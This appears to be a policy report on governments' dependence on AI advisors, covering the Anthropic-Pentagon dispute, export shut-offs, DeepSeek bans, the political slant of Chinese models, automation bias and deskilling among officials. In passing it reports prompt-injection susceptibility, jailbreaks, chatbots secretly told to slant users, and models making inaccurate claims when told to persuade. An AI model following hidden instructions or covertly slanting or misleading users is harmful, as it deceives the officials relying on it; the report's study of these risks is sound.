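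The government had far more power over Anthropic than its own spending gave it. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 because contractors and other customers might leave too. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures.

The government also wanted to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Officials discussed how to do so in April, while the two sides were in court. According to news reports cited in the judgment, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already deploying it.

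In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that the August judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He has a point, because a minister couldn't rely on an advisor that might refuse to analyse a lawful option during a crisis. But Anthropic's two restrictions had been in writing from the start, and the Pentagon had worked within them for two years. It could also have bought from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

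The punishment may harm the quality of advice more than the restrictions did, because it gives every other provider a stronger reason to build models that favour the administration. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this.

### The shut-off of June 2026

In mid-June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

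In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fable became available worldwide again after more than two weeks. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", tricks that get around a model's safeguards.

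The US government used its power over one company to cut off that company's customers around the world. A foreign ministry that used Fable had no part in the dispute or in setting the terms for the model's return. Its contract with Anthropic couldn't have protected it, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

The terms could matter to foreign governments for longer than the outage did. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He probably meant security against jailbreaks, which most allies would welcome. But an allied ministry that uses Fable can't easily find out whether that was all he meant.

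In a 7 July report, a UK parliamentary committee warned that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The committee also cited later limits on access to OpenAI's newest models. A British department that had responded to the June order by moving from Anthropic to OpenAI might therefore have run into the same problem. A second American supplier protects a foreign government if the first fails or raises its prices, but offers much less protection if Washington restricts exports.

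The two disputes also show that a provider's ability to cut off a model depends on where the model runs. Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed, but it could suspend Fable for customers everywhere because they used it as an online service. A government with sensitive work might therefore ask for a copy that runs on computers it controls, if the provider will agree and export rules allow it.

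### The case for relying on a few suppliers

Concentration would matter less if governments could easily change suppliers, and in some ways they can. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract for the US Food and Drug Administration. Redbox could use models from three companies, so a department can design its tools to make switching easier. Falling prices also make it cheaper to keep a second model available, though not to retest instructions or retrain staff.

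Open-weight models offer more protection, because no provider can withdraw a copy that a department has already downloaded. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the UK's Department for Business and Trade has looked into running models on its own systems. A department that does this has to pay for the computers and find staff to maintain them. Whether states should go further and build sovereign models is a larger question, since that costs far more than downloading one.

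The best argument for buying from the leading companies is that their models are usually better. The UK government dropped Redbox because private companies' tools outperformed it, according to Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026). A weaker model can also give worse advice without anyone noticing. In the European Parliament study, the small open-weight model Phi-4 lost far more of the middle speakers' views than GPT-5 did. A ministry that chose Phi-4 to guard against a rare shut-off would have missed people's arguments in its daily work.

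A ministry can use the best model for most of its work and keep an open-weight one for outages. Suppose the best model produces a sound briefing 90% of the time and the open-weight one does so 80% of the time. A ministry that writes 20 briefings a week would get about 104 more unsound ones a year if it used only the open-weight model instead of the best one. If it switched to the open-weight model only during a two-week outage, it would get about four more. This assumes that the switch works on the first day. A ministry that has never tested its second model may spend the whole outage rewriting instructions and waiting for security approval.

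The ministry can also bargain better if it keeps a second model ready, because it can credibly threaten to switch. It could send a tenth of its routine work to that model all year, which would keep the model's instructions up to date and give staff some practice with it. It should also list which tools and briefings rely on which model, so that staff don't have to find out after losing access, as the US health department apparently did.

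## Do bans on foreign models and home-built models help?

Governments can forbid officials to use a foreign model they distrust, or build their own if they fear losing access. Many governments have restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled the best American ones when it came out in January 2025. Fewer have built a substitute, and some of the substitutes are based on Chinese models.

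### Who banned DeepSeek, and why

A Reuters list in Insurance Journal (2026) gives these restrictions on official use.

| Government | Date | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | February 2025 | No DeepSeek on government devices | Security |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | No DeepSeek in government departments | Security, data reaching China, censorship |
| South Korea (industry ministry) | February 2025 | Temporary block for employees | Security |
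| India (finance ministry) | February 2025 | Staff asked to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT | Confidential documents |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | No DeepSeek services in public administration | Data security |
| Netherlands | By July 2025 | No DeepSeek app for civil servants | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes |

The United States restricted DeepSeek piecemeal. The Pentagon's information systems agency blocked it in January 2025, and some states later banned it along with other Chinese apps, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. Commerce Department bureaus banned it on government devices in March, Freifeld (2025) reported in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*.

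Most of these measures are rules that employers set for their own staff and devices. They don't stop private citizens from using DeepSeek, and they don't require anyone to show that its advice is bad. Privacy regulators can also limit public access. In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority announced a halt to new downloads of the app after DeepSeek admitted neglecting some of the authority's rules. The app returned in April.

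The main worry was where the data went. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek keeps users' requests and uploaded files on computers in China, so an official who asked it to improve a negotiating brief would be sending the brief there. This is a good reason for a ban even if every answer is perfect. Of the six governments in the table, only Taiwan also complained about censorship. India's finance ministry treated the American and Chinese chatbots alike.

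### How far the answers lean

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 did this in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions.

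That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. These figures aren't comparable with September's because the questions changed. CAISI's published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026 focused on other matters, such as capability, cost and security.

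CAISI is hardly neutral, because its parent department promotes American AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the September results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A British or Japanese minister could make the same argument about American models. But academics have found a similar pattern. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the others refused at most 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

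The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weak technology can't explain most of it. Pan and Xu think government regulation is an important cause but point out that their comparison can't prove it. Seven of the nine models also date from 2023.

The political alignment of Chinese models may matter even to a ministry that rarely asks about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, reports an experiment in which four Chinese models were asked the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 mentioned Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows how often material about China displaced much or all of the answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

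| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

The models answered each question only once in each language, and Claude, an American competitor's model, scored the answers. The models also ran on an outside service that may have added instructions. Still, the differences between topics are large. Questions about food, education and most economic subjects got clean answers. The welfare minister's official could probably ask about fraud software without trouble unless her questions turned to surveillance, which was one of Kimi's problem topics. A foreign ministry would run into such topics every week.

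*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, describes a case that is harder to spot than an answer about Australia that praises the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers asked Kimi's website to recommend exchange programmes that preserve the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. In six separate attempts, it put a Xinjiang study tour first. One of the universities behind the tour had worked with Xinjiang's government on publicity for foreigners. An official who didn't know this would see an ordinary list of programmes.

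### Does running the model at home remove the slant?

A ministry can download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on its own machines, so that no data goes to China. CAISI did much the same when it tested GLM-5.2 on cloud servers under its own control. Running the model this way addresses the reason most governments gave for their bans, but it doesn't remove the model's slant, because much of that comes from training.

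DeepSeek's app has two layers of control, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains. Training shapes what the model tends to answer, and filters on the company's servers can interrupt or overwrite the answer. Running the model elsewhere removes only the filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored and that three other models did not treat as unsafe. The censorship persisted when they ran R1 privately. In 97% of these cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing. The researchers chose the questions because R1 failed on them, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the censorship.

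Running a model locally can make its slant worse. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking stayed close to official Chinese positions on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Kimi's website gave balanced answers on both, apparently because it could search the web and find sources such as Human Rights Watch. A ministry that, for security, ran the model on a network cut off from the internet would lose those sources.

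Another option is retraining. Independent groups have taught R1 to answer questions it used to refuse, with little loss of ability. But refusals are the easiest part of the problem to detect, and a model that no longer refuses may still give the official line. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of which had built on Chinese models, and found none entirely free of official Chinese guidance. One of them, a Malaysian assistant called NurAI that was built on DeepSeek's V3, gave a balanced answer about the history of Taiwan "as its own country". When the researchers misspelt "its" as "it's", it answered that Taiwan had always been part of China, which a test using only the correct spelling would have missed.

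Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded that study, which mostly asked each question three times. It is good evidence that the slant can survive retraining, but it gives little idea of how often that happens.

American models have political leanings too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared the internal activity of two small models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It found a pattern in Qwen that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama pattern made the model assert American superiority. Such patterns may rarely affect ordinary answers, but a European ministry that replaces a Chinese model with an American one should still test the replacement.

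A model run on a ministry's own machines can also have security problems. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Someone could hide such an instruction in a response to a public consultation. Not all Chinese models have this weakness, though. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.

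### Buying a banned model under another name

A ban on DeepSeek's app won't necessarily stop a department from buying a product built on DeepSeek's model. Chinese developers often use licences that let other companies build on a model without naming it. Japan's economy ministry gave 100 million yen (about $647,000) in grants to Abeja, a company developing Japanese models, and Abeja built on the Chinese model Qwen2.5. When Colville and colleagues asked Abeja's model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, one of its answers included a statement that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

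Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies disclose which model their product is built on. They also point out that current EU law may discourage companies from fixing a model's slant, because a company that substantially retrains a model takes on heavier legal duties than one that only deploys it. A ministry can already require suppliers to disclose the underlying model in its contracts. Without that requirement, a ban on certain models is easy to break by accident.

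### What "sovereign" can mean

A sovereign model is one that a state can build, or at least run and modify, without a foreign party's permission. Politicians also use the word for much weaker arrangements, such as a data centre on home soil. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest, and the servers could become useless if those companies or their governments restricted access.

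To run and modify a model, the state needs its parameters, suitable machines and skilled staff. Without the staff, it can't fix the model's existing faults. Training a model from scratch also gives the state a say in the data and the rules, but costs much more. A state can instead rely on a company subject to its laws, which gives its courts some power over the supplier but doesn't necessarily give officials the parameters.

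Switzerland's public research institutions trained their own model, Apertus, while France has turned to a French company, Mistral. Singapore's government has backed a model trained on Qwen3, which repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not others when Colville and colleagues tested it.

A local model may bring little independence, as Malaysia's NurAI shows. Its maker, Zetrix, operates the country's e-government services and hopes government bodies will use the model. DeepSeek staff helped build it. Zetrix also set up an AI centre with an enterprise owned by the Chinese province of Guangxi, and the province put 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) into the project. NurAI suits local religious law and languages better than a foreign model would, but Malaysia would still depend on China for much of the money and expertise behind it.

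### The British committee's warning

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) warned in July that Britain might not be able to count on its allies. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons on 9 July that the American shut-off of Anthropic's models had proved there was "a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

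Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that the committee criticised the government's idea of "sovereignty as leverage", in which Britain can have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of the technology. The committee asked ministers to say what they mean by technological sovereignty and identify where the country depends on others. The government had declined to list its sovereign capabilities on national security grounds. Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* quotes the committee's reply that this secrecy probably hides nothing from Russia and China but leaves British companies "in the dark".

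The committee's inquiry page listed no government reply in late July. The closest thing to a reply came the day after publication, when the technology secretary told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. That ambitious list does not specify which departments need a British model or what for. The committee's inquiry does not help answer this, because it concentrated on health, quantum technology and space.

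### What a home-built model would and wouldn't fix

A state that trains and runs its own model can't have it switched off from abroad, but it would probably get weaker advice. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in the spring. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, matched an American model from the previous December. Specialised AI companies built both models, and most states would do worse. The Oxford researchers doubt that any middle-sized power could reach the frontier alone.

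Being six or eight months behind matters more for some work than others. On a set of very hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. These results suggest that a ministry could answer many factual questions with an older model, while a cyber defence agency would be at a serious disadvantage, though neither test resembles a ministerial briefing.

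The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* argues that governments should seek secure access instead of building national champions, because even tens of billions of dollars may not buy a lasting place among the leaders. This is a persuasive objection to competing with OpenAI, but a less persuasive reason to own nothing, since the June order showed that a foreign government can override an access agreement.

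A home-built model is also easier for the home government to slant. An American administration has to put pressure on a company, whereas a ministry that trains its own model can choose the training data. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. When asked in English, it gave the facts about abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. A minister who relied on the Arabic answers would know less about those prisons than someone who asked in English.

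The Oxford researchers propose that Britain build a model jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, much as European countries created the aircraft maker Airbus together. The partners would share the cost, and if several governments had access to the training records, it would be harder for any one of them to tamper with the model unnoticed. But the governments would have to agree on what counts as a neutral answer, and a partner could leave.

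### Combining suppliers with a fallback

Most governments can get much of the protection without training their own models. Suppose each American supplier has a 5% chance of dropping out in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a 3% chance that the US government cuts off all of them.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every model |
|---|---|
| One American supplier | 7.9% |
| Two American suppliers | 3.2% |
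| Three American suppliers | 3.0% |
| One American supplier and a local open-weight model that works nine times in ten | 0.8% |

The third supplier adds almost nothing, while the local model helps a lot even though it sometimes fails. Contract exit terms, such as a long notice period and the right to keep instructions and records after leaving, protect against a supplier that raises its prices or retires a model, but not against an order blocking exports.

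Bans also affect the fallback, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Banning DeepSeek's app does a government little harm, since officials have plenty of other chatbots. Banning every Chinese model, including copies on the government's own machines, would leave it with a weaker fallback. The broader ban is probably still worthwhile for a foreign ministry, given how these models answer questions about human rights or Taiwan. A tax office could reasonably allow a Chinese model if it tested the model in the language its staff use and kept it away from instructions hidden in outside documents.

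## Do officials notice bad AI advice, and can they keep the skill to check it?

A ministry can choose its AI advisor carefully, or run its own, and still receive a bad briefing. It then depends on the official who reads the briefing to notice the problem. She may miss it, and she may lose the skill to spot such problems after a few years of leaving the reading and drafting to a model.

### Accepting errors and missing gaps

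Automation bias causes two kinds of mistake. An official may accept something false, such as a summary claiming that the evaluators of the fraud software recommended a national rollout. She may also miss something because the system didn't flag it, such as the 310 people whose payments stopped by mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people made both mistakes with older automated systems in aviation and monitoring, and there is now evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

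People also reject good advice from algorithms, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Making officials more suspicious of AI could therefore lead them to reject more good advice, even if they also catch more bad advice.

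### Wrong advice in experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most. A short AI course might therefore make officials more trusting of AI advice, though the study didn't randomise what people knew. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake.

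Kahn and colleagues repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covered the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture. After statistical adjustment, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

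The researchers think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to chance. The gap in results remained after adjusting for these scores, although five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the advisor as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good judgement, but they had randomised whether the advice was right separately, so the description did not predict it. Officials may likewise trust a model more once it has passed a government review, even on questions the review never covered.

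Neither experiment could measure how often people miss what a system fails to flag, and identifying aircraft is very different from writing briefings. A trial at Ireland's central bank used tasks closer to office work. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) gave 143 staff a document task and a data task. Staff with AI scored 17% higher on the document task and finished it 34% faster, but they scored 12% lower on the data task and saved no significant time. They presumably didn't realise that their work on the data task was worse than it would have been without AI. The OECD still says only that automation bias may happen among civil servants who design policy, and it asks for more research.

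### Slanted advice and persuasive advice

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a city mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and settled on a final version. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean liberal or conservative.

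Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by an average of 6.6 percentage points and raised education by 5.0. Democrats who talked to the conservative one cut education by 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Participants who recognised the bias shifted their allocations about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less, but this was only a correlation. The model, GPT-3.5, is now very old, and its instructions were heavy-handed. The participants' behaviour may be a better guide to how people in an office would use a chatbot, since 48% of participants asked for its opinion and only 20% asked for facts.

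A model can change people's minds without being told to. In Hewitt and colleagues' study comparing chatbots with deliberative polls, about 44% of the people who discussed policy with a model said it had changed their views. Some had probably just learned something, so a change of mind is not evidence of manipulation.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a model persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, which in most cases had been told to persuade them on a political issue. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point on a 100-point scale. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence had a larger effect, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people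 retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

When told to persuade people with information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more convincing. Accuracy probably fell because the model had to produce a lot of evidence quickly.

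This is awkward for a civil service, which teaches its staff that a good briefing is full of evidence. But inaccuracy at this level is easy to detect. If 38% of the claims are wrong, an official who checks five at random has a 91% chance of finding at least one. The same check would not catch a one-sided selection of true claims.

### Errors that outsiders found

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. According to Newsday (2025), the report cost A$440,000 and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that don't exist. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problems and alerted the media.

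According to letters released by the department, DEWR, a journalist asked on 22 August about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of which the report cited on five pages. Crawford had confirmed that she wrote neither. Deloitte then told the finance department that it had used generative AI to complete citations and summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised to it for the errors without mentioning AI as the cause. It demanded the return of the final payment, A$97,587, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

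Deloitte (2025) admitted in its apology that it had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes". An internal team rechecked the whole report, and Deloitte sent DEWR a new version in September. That version also needed correcting, since DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists a further update in February 2026.

Deloitte maintained that the errors didn't affect its findings. It may be right, but readers need references to judge that. The firm had agreed with DEWR to use AI tools to analyse computer code, but the errors came from what it called publishing tasks. A department that reviews only the analytical uses of AI could miss similar errors.

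Similar cases have followed. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026) reports that The Guardian found six faulty citations in a study that Australia's government had used to support its social media ban for children. The study's producers said they had used ChatGPT only to edit text. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the US health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on non-existent citations.

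These cases don't show how often officials miss errors, because nobody reports the ones officials catch. The cases show the kind of error outsiders can prove, such as a nonexistent book, which they can check for in a library catalogue. Rudge also knew the field well enough to be suspicious. A department needs staff with that kind of knowledge, and AI may make them harder to find.

### Do people lose the skill?

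The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% across the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI.

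If the AI caused this decline, experts became noticeably worse within three months at a task they had performed thousands of times. But the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so the cause may have been something else, such as a change in the patients or the workload. The doctors might also have been paying less attention without losing any skill, in which case they could recover quickly.

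The result applies only partly to policy work. Spotting a growth on a screen is a fast visual skill that a doctor can practise many times a day, whereas judging whether a trial supports a national rollout is slower and draws on knowledge that probably fades over years instead of months. But a clinic can notice a decline by counting the adenomas its doctors find, while most ministries have no measure of how good their analysis is.

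New staff may be at greater risk than experts because they may never learn the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others scored 67%. Some of the AI users did well, mostly those who asked it to explain things as well as write code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. A junior official who has only ever edited a model's drafts may therefore overestimate her ability to write one.

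*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) names deskilling as a risk for policymakers and advises them to keep the capacity to work without a model, but offers no measurements. A department could measure deskilling by asking a few officials each year to write a briefing unaided, and having markers score these alongside briefings from earlier years without knowing the dates.

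### How Congress lost its technology analysts

An institution can also lose analytic capacity by closing the office that provides it. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to advise it on technical subjects. By the 1990s the OTA had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year. It produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence, and was overseen by a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government ended its funding, and the office closed that September.

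Critics said that the OTA's reports often arrived too late to affect a vote, that other agencies did similar work and that some of its studies leaned left. Newt Gingrich, then speaker of the House, argued that members could talk to scientists directly. Defenders replied that members needed someone to tell them which scientists to ask and what the answers meant. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the OTA had survived by staying neutral. Its neutrality also left it with few allies willing to defend it.

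Nobody has measured what Congress lost by closing the OTA. The same majority cut House committee staff by about a third, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) also shrank sharply in the 1990s, so nobody can isolate the effect of closing one small office. The GAO tried a technology assessment in 2002 but set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019, 24 years after the closure. That year the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the GAO and Congress's research service instead of reviving the OTA. That was reasonable, but it also suggests that Congress had long been short of this expertise.

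The OTA closed after a public vote, but a ministry could lose as many analysts without one, by not replacing those who retire. The savings would appear in the next budget, but the ministry might not notice the lost expertise until it had to dispute a model's answer.

### Why "a human in the loop" is too vague

Governments often promise to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews what the AI produces. The phrase can describe an official who has two days to review a draft, the original documents and the right to reject it, but also one who approves 200 summaries in a morning without ever seeing the sources. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) warns that people can't oversee AI without enough time, relevant expertise and the authority or confidence to challenge it.

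Even people with the authority to reject AI advice may use that authority badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations, and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A useful rule would therefore state who checks the advice, which documents they see, how long they have and what happens when they object, and would require some evidence that they catch errors.

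### Four ways to keep the check working

The quickest measure is for officials to form a view before they see the model's answer. Training Journal's *Generative AI rollout in government* recommends that they first write a ministerial briefing without AI. Doing so would use up most of the time the tool saves, but a paragraph setting out the expected answer and the main doubts might take only 20 minutes. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found this too, but people liked the most effective designs least, so busy officials may skip the step.

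Answering before seeing the advice is also only a partial remedy. People did this in both aircraft experiments, and some still abandoned their answer for a wrong one. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about municipal tasks and then saw advice. When two AI sources advised them, they gave their own first estimate only about a third of the weight. Suppose an official correctly estimates that the fraud software saves £3 million a year, and two models both tell her £6 million. With those weights, she would settle on £5 million. Her written estimate would still be useful, because a colleague could ask why she had changed it so much.

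A department can also have analysts redo a random sample of the work by hand, without seeing the AI's version. If it produces 400 briefings a year and redoing one takes three days, a 5% sample is 20 briefings and takes 60 working days, a little over a quarter of one analyst's year. If one briefing in ten has a serious fault, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one in fifty does, the chance falls to 33%. Redoing briefings also gives analysts regular practice, which reviewing finished drafts wouldn't.

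Few departments seem to have tried this. In 2024 DSIT and the culture department commissioned something similar, in which one researcher reviewed the evidence on technology and growth by hand and another used AI. Because only one researcher used each method, differences between the reviews could have come from the researchers as easily as from the tools. A department would need to have two people redo some of the same briefings to measure how much human analysts differ from each other.

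Planting errors in AI advice directly tests whether officials catch them. Airports test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and telling the screener straight afterwards. The practice addresses people's known tendency to miss things that rarely appear. In Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching for tools in simulated luggage missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people similarly made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems. As AI advisors improve, officials may therefore become worse at catching the mistakes that remain.

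A department could remove an important caveat from 30 AI summaries a year and count how often officials notice. If they caught 12 (40%) and also found eight real omissions that year, there were probably about 20 real omissions in total, 12 of them undetected. This assumes that real omissions are as easy to spot as planted ones, and 30 tests give only a rough figure. Each test might take an hour, and someone has to restore every caveat before the paper reaches a minister. Staff may also resent being tricked, so the results should be used to improve the process, not to appraise individuals. The method is well established in airports, but there seems to be no published trial with policy officials.

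Protected specialist posts are the most expensive of the four. Five analysts at £90,000 each, including overheads, would cost £450,000 a year, and a finance ministry will ask what they do that the model can't. The evidence for such posts comes from individual cases, such as the Energy Department's dissent over Iraq's aluminium tubes, rather than from trials. The posts would fail if the specialists spent their days approving AI drafts and lost their own skills, so they should do the hand re-analysis and design the planted errors. A department that can't afford five could keep one or two on the subjects where a mistake would do the most harm, and let them delay a briefing when they disagree with it.

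## Can one AI model check another?

An analyst may need days to redo a briefing by hand, so departments will be tempted to have a second AI model check the first one's work. This helps if the two models make different mistakes. If they make the same ones, the second model will miss them, and officials will trust the flawed briefing more than they would have without the check.

### What agreement is worth

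Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions about a briefing, such as whether an audit supports a claim, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.1% of the time and all three are right 72.9%. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong 0.14% of the time.

Now suppose that the three models are all right or all wrong together on half the questions, and err independently on the rest. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are now wrong together 5.05% of the time (half of 10% plus half of 0.1%) and all right 81.45% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about 5.8% of the time, more than 40 times as often as when the models err independently on every question. An official who knew only how accurate each model was couldn't tell the two cases apart.

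Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always err together. In the second example above, ρ is 0.5. When their estimates are averaged, n advisors are as accurate as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If each estimate has an average squared error of σ², the average of n estimates has an error of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent estimates has an error of σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the formula.

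If the errors of five AI advisors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the five are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent advisors. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

### How often models make the same mistakes

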